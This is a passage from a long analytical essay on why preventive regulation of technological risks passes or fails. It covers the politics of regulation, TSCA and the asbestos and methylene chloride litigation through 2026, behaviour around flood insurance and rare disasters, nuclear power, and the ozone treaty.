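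A weak rule is thus an ordinary result of this kind of politics, and low salience makes it weaker but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The model fits the fight over the 1938 drug law, where the apple growers and publishers won concessions but did not stop the bill. It would also fit many other outcomes. Peltzman acknowledged that the basic model can't predict whether the balance will fall near one extreme or the other until someone works out how votes respond to gains and losses.

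In his 2021 essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman conceded that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps most of the time, and that economists still have no good theory of how regulation begins or ends. He thought capture theory was better at explaining what happens once the industry has learned to deal with the new agency.

Organised opposition can block a reform one year and fail to stop it a few years later. Peltzman described an example from his own time in government. In 1971 he worked on a plan to open trucking and railways to competition. Gerald Ford, then leader of the Republicans in the House, ordered the White House to drop it, because nearly every member had truckers and a union branch in their district. As president in 1975, Ford asked for a bill on the same subject, and within five years Congress had passed everything in the 1971 plan. By then the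 truckers' lobby had largely collapsed. Peltzman attributed the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions the government was losing on a bankrupt railway.

### The laws of 1966 to 1976

Four laws that Congress passed between 1966 and 1976 were harder for these theories to explain. They covered car safety (1966), air pollution and workplace safety (both 1970), and industrial chemicals (1976). Each imposed large costs on a fairly small number of companies to benefit nearly everyone. Taken literally, Olson's theory implied that the beneficiaries would never organise, and Stigler's implied that the companies would usually win.

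One way to rescue the theories is to look for firms that gained from the rules. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between such firms and moral campaigners "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday drinking for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them to shut down their legal competitors. Melnick gives the example of a 1977 law that in effect required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists had allied with eastern producers of dirty coal, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner western mines. But Melnick notes that the firms in these alliances usually have less influence than the campaigners. The eastern coal companies could not have won alone, and profiting from a law does not show that a firm caused it.

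Wilson, a political scientist, thought capture theory was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies worked. According to Contemporary Thinkers, this research led to the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, which also developed a scheme he had first sketched in 1973. The scheme sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
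|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics, such as unions and employers fighting over labour practices | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics, such as local river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics, such as social security |

Most preventive rules for technological risks belong in the entrepreneurial cell, because the firms know what they would pay and the public hardly notices what it would gain. Wilson thought such rules could pass if a policy entrepreneur drew public attention to the issue. In his earlier account, as set out in Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), campaigners build the issue around an evil, preferably one linked to a named company, and legislators have much to gain by publicising it.

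The lawyer Ralph Nader was the model. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the design of American cars. The press took up his cause after learning that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. Congress passed the car safety law in 1966 over the objections of well-organised business groups.

Nader got around Olson's problem without organising consumers. Melnick, following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, says Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, and journalists and rival candidates spread the labels. Legislators could no longer assume that voters would stay inattentive. After Nader had aroused voters a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough to sway a vote in Congress. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records.

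Those groups also found ways to raise money. Some offered members calendars and discounts, as Olson would have expected. Foundations funded others at first, and some later relied on legal fees collected after winning lawsuits. Melnick thinks that in the long run most depended on people who gave small sums because they believed in the cause, which a strict reading of Olson rules out.

The reformers had read Bernstein and tried to protect the new agencies from capture. They wrote detailed duties and deadlines into the statutes and let citizens sue agencies that failed to act. Melnick judges that they largely succeeded in environmental policy, where rules became stricter over time and business spent enormous sums on pollution control.

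### Whether Wilson's scheme predicts anything

Wilson's account describes the car safety law well, but a theory should also identify in advance which rules will pass. A costly rule that passed without a champion would count against his account. However, every bill has a sponsor, so a historian can always find a champion for a law that passed, and the champions who failed are less well documented. Melnick reports that nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but Congress did not pass them until 1990. Polls showed wide support throughout, and the bills stayed in the same cell of the table. Melnick doubts that any simple model can predict or explain laws of this size.

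Gustavsson objects instead that a policy's cell depends on the starting point. An income tax may take from the rich to benefit the many, but when a government proposes cutting the top rate from 65% to 60%, people see a gain for a few at the cost of everyone else. The same applies to a safety rule. Passing it is entrepreneurial politics, but a later proposal to relax it has concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, which makes it client politics and gives the industry the advantage. Wilson had partly allowed for this by separating new policies from amendments to old ones. Together, Wilson's distinction and Gustavsson's objection imply that a preventive rule needs a champion both to pass it and to keep it in place.

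In 1974 Wilson made a testable claim, that sponsors of such bills have little reason to compromise because a moral crusade loses its force once its leaders start to bargain. The drug bill of the 1930s does not fit this claim, and the chemicals law fits it even less.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

President Nixon's administration proposed a law on toxic chemicals in 1971. Existing laws covered medicines, pesticides and pollution from factories, but no agency had general authority over the thousands of other substances that companies made and sold. Both chambers of Congress passed bills in 1972 and again in 1973 but could not agree on a common text, mainly because they disagreed about how far the government should screen chemicals before sale.

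Several poisonings then changed the politics. Regulators found PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment, in the Hudson River. In Michigan, a supplier mixed a flame retardant into cattle feed by mistake, and in Virginia, workers making the insecticide Kepone fell ill. President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in October 1976.

Its sponsors had compromised on nearly everything that would decide how much the law prevented:

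- About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed there, and nobody had to show that they were safe.
- A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first.
- To order tests on a chemical that might be dangerous, the EPA generally needed some evidence of danger, which was often what the tests were for.
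- To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that its risk was unreasonable after weighing costs and benefits, and then choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. If a company sued, the agency needed substantial evidence for its case.

The burden of proof mattered most. The 1938 drug law required a company to show that a new medicine was safe, whereas TSCA required the regulator to show that a chemical was dangerous, and the companies held much of the information. Evidence about most industrial chemicals was missing, so the regulator could not prove they were dangerous, and most stayed on the market whether they were safe or not.

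PCBs were the exception, because Congress banned most uses of them in the Act itself and the EPA did not have to argue for a ban from scratch. They were an unusually easy target because they were a notorious pollutant with only one American manufacturer. Voters who remembered that Congress had acted had no simple way to find out that little had been done about the other chemicals. David Cavers had suspected the opponents of the 1938 drug law of seeking a similar outcome.

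### Asbestos in court

Asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral widely used for insulation, should have been the easiest remaining case. By the 1980s, no one seriously disputed that breathing the fibres causes cancer and other lung disease, usually decades later. After about ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that would have phased out most uses.

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The central reason was that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome approach (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). The agency had compared a ban with doing little, but the court wanted it to assess the milder options in between. The court also found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence (Workers' Compensation,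 *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit*, 2026).

The judges' argument about costs had merit. They calculated that banning asbestos in pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200m to $300m and save about seven lives over 13 years, or some $30m to $40m per life. But the EPA estimated that the whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450m to $800m, or roughly $2m to $5m per life. A narrower ban might have kept most of the benefit and dropped the expensive parts. The EPA could have proposed one, but for decades it did not try again to ban asbestos under TSCA. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the court's decision led the agency to give low priority to its power to restrict chemicals. In the Act's first 40 years, the EPA used that power on only about five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

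Peltzman's model fits this episode better than capture does. Congress had given the public a law but had also given the industry conditions that made the law hard to use, so the industry then needed to win only one case. Few voters followed the wording of a standard of proof, and political scientists now call bargaining over such details quiet politics. Capture describes the episode poorly because the regulator wanted the ban and spent a decade on it, whereas Bernstein predicted that officials would come to serve the asbestos companies. Nor had the industry acquired the law in Stigler's sense.

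The ruling probably mattered less for asbestos than for other chemicals. American asbestos consumption had already fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak, as victims sued and manufacturers found substitutes. The lawsuits drove the largest manufacturer into bankruptcy in 1982, but they reduced asbestos use only after millions of workers had breathed it. Makers of a less notorious chemical would have faced no comparable pressure if victims could not connect their illnesses to it.

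### The 2016 amendments and the rules now

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016 with support from both parties and from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. The new law removed the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to decide first, without considering cost, whether a risk was unreasonable. It also set deadlines for reviewing older chemicals. The industry also gained, because states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves and companies wanted one national standard. According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, an EPA finding that a use of a chemical is safe now preempts, or overrides, state restrictions on that use.

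The EPA finished its first asbestos evaluation under the new terms in 2020 and in March 2024 issued a rule covering chrysotile, the only type still in commercial use in the United States. According to Rodgers (2026), in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*, the rule phases out six uses and stops chlorine manufacturers from importing the mineral. But some companies have up to 12 years to comply, and campaigners complain that the rule does not protect mechanics who handle old parts.

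Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it did too little. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked for time to reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In May 2026 the industry groups stopped disputing the EPA's assessment of the risk. A campaigner told Rodgers that the evidence had become too strong to fight. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports instead that the groups dropped the claim because the affected companies were already complying and would gain nothing by winning it.

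On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains that none of the groups had submitted adequate evidence in time to show that the rule harmed them or their members. The rule remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. Campaigners say that asbestos-related disease kills 40,000 Americans a year. Whatever the true figure, most of these people breathed the fibres decades ago, so a rule made in 2024 could not prevent their deaths.

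Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent and paint stripper that causes cancer and whose fumes can kill. The agency had spent ten years on the case. Its rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 with strict limits on workers' exposure. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*, the judges thought the EPA had exaggerated the risk by ignoring some studies and workers' protective equipment. That objection is a reasonable demand for evidence about actual exposure. The judges also held that the EPA could not judge the chemical as a whole and then regulate every use, so the agency now has the extra work of making a separate finding for each use.

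Several other rules are also in court or under review.

| Chemical | Court of appeals | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Fifth Circuit | Rule in force, lawfulness undecided |
| Methylene chloride | Fifth Circuit | Court struck down the rule |
| Perchloroethylene | Fifth Circuit | Case paused |
| Trichloroethylene | Third Circuit | EPA has asked for a pause to consider the methylene chloride ruling |
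| Carbon tetrachloride | Eighth Circuit | Case paused while the EPA considers changes |
| DecaBDE, a flame retardant | Ninth Circuit | Court told the EPA to consider covering more |

Courts do not always side with industry. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* reports that judges found in May 2026 that the EPA had not adequately dealt with waste, recycling and sewage sludge.

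Even without hostile rulings, the EPA would need a very long time to work through the chemicals that Congress left in use in 1976. The 2016 law requires it to have at least 20 evaluations under way at once. At that minimum, if each case took ten years, as methylene chloride did, the agency would finish two a year. If only one in a hundred of the original 62,000 chemicals needs a restriction, the EPA would have 620 to get through, which would take 310 years. At five years each, closer to the law's intended pace, they would take 155 years.

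## How people judge rare disasters

Most homeowners at risk of flooding in the United States did not buy flood insurance, even when the government paid part of the price. Olson and Stigler's argument that voters ignore technical policies because each has little at stake does not explain this failure to guard against a rare disaster. The owners' own homes were at stake, and a buyer gets the whole benefit of the insurance, so there is no collective action problem.

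### Flood insurance that few people bought

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 and heavily subsidised the premiums, but by mid-1972 fewer than 3,000 of the country's 21,000 flood-prone communities had joined. Rapid City, South Dakota, had qualified in 1971, but its residents held only 29 policies when a disastrous flood struck in June 1972.

The economist Howard Kunreuther led a three-year study of why homeowners do or don't buy flood and earthquake insurance. *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and about 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Half of those interviewed had insurance. According to the book version, *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), the timing was lucky because in 1974 most uninsured owners had heard of the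 insurance and lenders had not yet forced many people to buy it.

The researchers compared two models of the decision. In the expected utility model, an owner weighs the chance of a flood, the likely damage and the premium, so a subsidy should lead more owners to buy insurance. In the sequential model, an owner considers insurance only after a recent disaster or publicity makes the hazard seem worth attention, and until then won't notice how cheap the policy is.

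The interviews favoured the sequential model. More than 60% of the uninsured did not know that they were eligible. Of the uninsured owners in flood areas who named the most they would pay, 27% named more than the actual premium. Owners who thought the hazard serious and knew someone with a policy were 55 percentage points more likely to be insured than owners with neither characteristic. Part of that gap may reflect where people lived, since more people have insured neighbours where floods are common. Income and education made little difference.

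Most owners, insured or not, expected no federal aid, even when they anticipated large losses. This contradicts a popular explanation that they expected the government to rescue them.

In laboratory games, participants insured against small, likely losses more readily than against large, unlikely ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that standard theory predicts the opposite, because a cautious person should most want protection from a loss that is rare and ruinous. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people ignore a loss if its probability seems below some threshold. The researchers suggested quoting the risk over 10 or 25 years instead of one. For example, a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

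Many of these homeowners supported rules. More than three-quarters of those in flood areas thought it fair for lenders to require insurance, which means many uninsured homeowners must have agreed. In the same areas, 56% favoured land-use regulations, although only a quarter knew of any where they lived. In one part of New York State, local leaders played down the insurance program because the land-use rules that came with it were politically sensitive. Although support for rules was broad, few people were paying enough attention to press those leaders.

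In 1973, Congress made flood insurance a condition of most new mortgages in flood zones. By September 1976 owners held more than 739,000 residential policies, but voluntary demand remained weak. In *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), the National Science Foundation reported that researchers thought the original findings still held. *Paying the Price* (1998), a review of disaster insurance, reports that people who have lived through a disaster usually fear the hazard more, but only some of them then protect themselves.

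### Availability and experience

The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, helps to explain these results. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008) repeats their example that more English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse because words that start with R are easier to recall. In another experiment, 99 people each heard 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Eighty of them thought there were more names of the sex with the famous people.

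Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because people usually remember common things more easily. But it can also mislead. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought murder killed more people than suicide, when in fact suicide killed more. Newspapers gave murder far more space. A rare danger that is often in the news can therefore seem common, while one with no recent example hardly seems possible.

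Ralph Hertwig, Elke Weber and two colleagues showed in 2004 that the way people learn about a risk also affects their choices. Half of their 100 students read the odds of each option. The rest pressed buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked before making one choice. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss resembles an insurance premium. It was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who learned by sampling.

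Small samples explain much of the difference between how people judge rare events when they learn the odds from experience and when they read them. In one experiment, a typical student sampled each option about seven times. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Critics argued that small samples explained the whole difference, but later reviews found that a smaller gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds. Weber applied the finding to climate change in 2006, arguing that people who judge it by the weather they have lived through have little reason to feel alarmed.

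But people sometimes neglect unlikely losses even when they know the odds, as the participants in Kunreuther's games did when they left such losses uninsured. A 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey may explain why results differ. When a loss became very unlikely, many participants would pay nothing to insure against it, while others offered far more than the average loss. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 papers, likewise reports that people either overestimate such events or dismiss them entirely, so an average of the two groups would describe almost nobody.

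### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of surveys in which he and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether the danger was voluntary, new or easy to control. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Dread predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard better than unfamiliarity did.

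In one exercise, groups ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first. The experts, of whom there were only 15, put it twentieth and cars first, roughly in line with yearly deaths. The non-experts were judging nuclear power by how many people a disaster could kill. They gave it the lowest estimate of deaths on the list for a normal year, but many expected tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous one.

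### The tragedy of the uncommons

The surveys covered hazards that people had at least heard a good deal about. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) considers catastrophes so rare that nobody alive has experienced one. In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see the stock shrink year after year, and societies sometimes learn to limit the catch. Wiener argues that societies get no such chance to learn from the rarest catastrophes, and that people neglect them for three reasons.

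One reason for the weak support is that people tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples of it, a habit called the availability heuristic. A catastrophe that has never happened, or not within living memory, leaves no examples to recall, so politicians hear little demand for protection. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Officials have also had no practice in managing the danger.

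He also blames mass numbing, the tendency for concern to stop growing, or even to shrink, as the number of victims rises. In a 2007 experiment, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named girl facing hunger but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A much larger replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues in 2023 found no such difference, so this is the weakest part of the argument. Some different evidence comes from a survey cited in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), which suggests that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes.

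The third reason is weak deterrence. A judgment-proof firm already has too little to fear from lawsuits. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, a later essay that Wiener co-wrote, adds that a large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts and governments that would impose the penalty, so the threat of punishment is not credible beforehand. Unlike the other two reasons, this one would apply even if a firm's managers judged the probability of disaster perfectly.

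Wiener's main proposal is to take precautions where society cannot learn from experience. He thinks this is a stronger argument for precaution than uncertainty about a risk, which many people cite. Regulators can often start with a loose rule for an uncertain risk and tighten it after a few small accidents, but they cannot do that if the first serious accident may also be the last. He therefore wants governments to look for such risks deliberately, and to analyse what harm a precaution might itself cause. In 1994, for example, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technique for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

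Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of what Slovic found for nuclear power. This prediction is hard to test fairly, because people who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to become experts on it.

Floods and droughts provide better evidence on learning from disasters. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compares 45 pairs of events, each pair in the same area. Precautions generally reduced the damage, but when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more damage, partly because engineers had built levees and reservoirs for smaller events. In two cases the damage fell anyway, after heavy investment and better management.

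Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, and several said that governments improve their safeguards only after a disaster. A United Nations health security specialist told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

### Alarm out of proportion

The same psychology can lead to too much regulation. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades* (1999), describe how public fear can reinforce itself. Someone publicises a danger, and people who know little about it assume that others have good reason to worry. People with doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Each expression of concern makes the danger easier to recall, which produces more concern. Activists, journalists and companies can start such a cascade deliberately.

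*Availability Cascades* discusses the case of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 an environmental group and a television programme presented it as a cause of cancer in children. Apple sales fell, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops in the United States. The EPA regarded a breakdown product of Alar as a probable human carcinogen but estimated the risk at well below the campaigners' figure, and critics still cite the case as a false alarm. The dispute is over how large the danger was, but public alarm would have spread in much the same way whether it was large or small.

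Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good. To limit the harm, they propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and creating a scientific database on risks that anyone could consult. The first proposal has a drawback if the claim about neglected risks is right, because it would also slow the response to a justified alarm.

Sunstein later described a related error, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants how much they would pay to avoid hypothetical risks. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay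 $1 and $18. If voters think this way about a dreaded risk, a politician would gain little by reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million, because voters would still want it eliminated.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988) because he thought people become safer largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In his view, a rule that requires proof of safety before any trial prevents the small failures that teach people how to avoid larger ones, and it keeps older, possibly more dangerous technologies in use. It also uses up money that could pay for hospitals and sound buildings. He accepted prevention for well-understood dangers but preferred resilience, the general capacity to recover, for unknown ones.

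Wiener also starts from our ignorance of future dangers but reaches the opposite conclusion about the largest ones, because recovery may be impossible. So the two disagree mainly about which risks are survivable. Even where Wiener is right, the costs of prevention add up. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each policy would be worth its cost alone, because each large programme leaves less income to pay for the next.

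### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power is the standard example of excessive fear. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that in Europe coal caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. Deaths from coal occur at a fairly steady rate and nobody can identify the victims, whereas a reactor accident is a distinct event. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to much stricter rules.

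The response to the Fukushima accident in 2011 supports Wildavsky's argument. Germany closed eight reactors that year and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power. In Japan, closing reactors raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people heated their homes less in cold weather as a result, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

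Critics argue that counting deaths per unit of electricity leaves out most of the damage from a nuclear accident. Fukushima forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes, and Wheatley and colleagues' cost estimates show how much a single accident can dominate the total cost. Estimates of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident also range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, depending mostly on how scientists count the effects of very low doses of radiation.

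It is unclear how much fear harmed the nuclear industry. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates were high, and construction costs were rising. Stricter rules caused some of the increase in costs, but researchers disagree about how much. Germany first legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident led it to revive that policy.

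The third dispute is whether the strict rules were excessive or have kept accidents rare. A low death rate under heavy regulation cannot show what the rate would have been under light regulation.

Nuclear power contradicts a simple version of the claim that preventive rules win weak support. The United States began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, before any of them had a serious accident. The industry was organised, and the government backed it, including the commission that licensed its reactors. But the public already associated the technology with the atomic bomb, so people could imagine a catastrophe without an accident at a power station.

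### What turns neglect into alarm

People can both neglect rare risks and overreact to them because they give little weight to the actual probability. They disregard a rare risk until something makes it easy to imagine, and may then demand its removal almost regardless of what that requires. Four features seem to turn neglect into overreaction: dread, a vivid image of the harm, a recent example, and someone to blame.

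| Case | Dread | Vivid and recent example | Culprit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding in Rapid City before June 1972 | Low | None | None | 29 insurance policies |
| Dinitrophenol in the 1930s | Moderate | Scattered injuries | Several sellers | No new law for years |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | High | About a hundred deaths within weeks | One company | Safety rule for new drugs |
| Alar, 1989 | High | Television report, no known victims | One manufacturer | Withdrawal within months |
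| Three Mile Island, 1979 | High | Accident with no immediate deaths | Plant operator | Stricter rules |

These labels are easy to assign after seeing how people reacted, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of the features. Dread is the best established, because Slovic and his colleagues measured it before Three Mile Island. The evidence that a culprit matters comes more from history than from experiments. Floods are vivid and can be recent, but their victims have nobody obvious to blame, so a flood may persuade a homeowner to buy insurance without creating any demand for a rule. When a company has caused the harm, angry people also know whom they want the government to regulate.

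In a 2014 study of American flood insurance, the economist Justin Gallagher separated the effect of learning about a flood from the effect of being damaged by one. After a flood, the number of policies rose by about 9% in the affected communities, and by about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but received the same local television stations. The increase faded and was gone within about nine years, although the chance of another flood was much the same as before.

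Vivid examples also influence what a rule covers. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that lawmakers increasingly write rules in response to notorious events that are often unrepresentative of the wider problem. When a few accidents are far larger than the rest, a rule designed around the latest one may be too strict for ordinary cases and still do little about the largest.

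## Ozone and the Year 2000 bug, two cases of prevention in time

Governments and companies acted against two technological risks of the late twentieth century before either had caused a disaster. The first was damage to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The second was the Year 2000 bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. Most people could not judge either risk for themselves, and no deaths had drawn attention to them. Both cases therefore count against the strong claim that such risks are always neglected.

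### The aerosol ban

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators because the alternatives were toxic or flammable. They later used CFCs in air conditioning, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. DuPont, an American chemical company, sold CFCs as Freon and by the mid-1970s had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

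According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont responded by helping to pay for research, asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warning that industries employing more than 200,000 Americans depended on CFCs. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

The campaign failed to protect CFC aerosols. Oregon banned them, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned most CFC aerosols under TSCA, the law that later proved hard to use against asbestos.

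Sunstein argues that the public responded as it did because people could easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield, and because giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice.

European governments had the same scientific papers but reacted differently. The European public was fairly indifferent, producers warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, had great influence over the British government. Most European countries settled for voluntary codes, as the claim predicts where public concern is weak. But Britain also had an economic reason to resist, because it earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs.

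### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

American regulation stalled too once spray cans no longer used CFCs. In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed a lobby by then, because the public had lost interest. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes.

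In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline, and researchers did not yet know whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. But a "hole" alarmed people more than a downward trend had, which made it a focusing event even though nobody could name a victim.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown by more than it had fallen in aerosols. Steed and McFarland found that further growth in CFC production would reduce ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested. That September the Alliance came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont followed.

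Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989 and required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times valued that business at $600m a year in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for poorer countries. The United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

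### What the treaty was worth

The US government estimated the costs and benefits twice. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. At the usual value for a life saved, and after discounting future years, the benefit was $1,328bn. The cost would be at most $13bn, so the benefit was about 100 times the cost.

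EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared several options, some of which also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire protection. Its figures are in 1985 dollars and extend to 2075.

| Option | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs only | $3,314bn | $7bn |
| 50% cut in CFCs and freeze on halons, close to the treaty | $3,575bn | $21bn |
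| The same measures by the United States alone | $1,373bn | $21bn |

A freeze alone would have brought 93% of the treaty's benefits for a third of its cost, because the EPA expected CFC use to keep growing until 2050 without controls, and that growth would have done most of the damage. Weakening a rule can therefore matter much less than in the worked example, where the weaker version lost most of the benefit.

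Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. Sunstein argues that this explains American support for the Montreal Protocol, because the country did not face a collective action problem. A post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) objects that Sunstein is rewriting history to make cost-benefit analysis the cause of the treaty.

The dates support the objection as far as the treaty's origins go. Moore wrote his memo in May 1987, nine years after the aerosol ban and five months after negotiations began. But the analysis may well have kept the administration from backing out. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its notes for a meeting with President Reagan that June, the Council of Economic Advisers admitted that it had at first been sceptical and had suspected environmentalists of raising a false alarm. It supported a strong treaty only after examining the data.

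### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. In a 1986 statement, the company said it had thought there was time for more research because any ozone loss would be gradual and world production of CFCs was not growing. Steed and McFarland's review removed the second reason, so the managers' explanation is plausible, but it does not account for DuPont's support of the treaty. In 1987 the company still said publicly that the science justified limiting production but not reducing it immediately, yet it backed an agreement to cut production by half.

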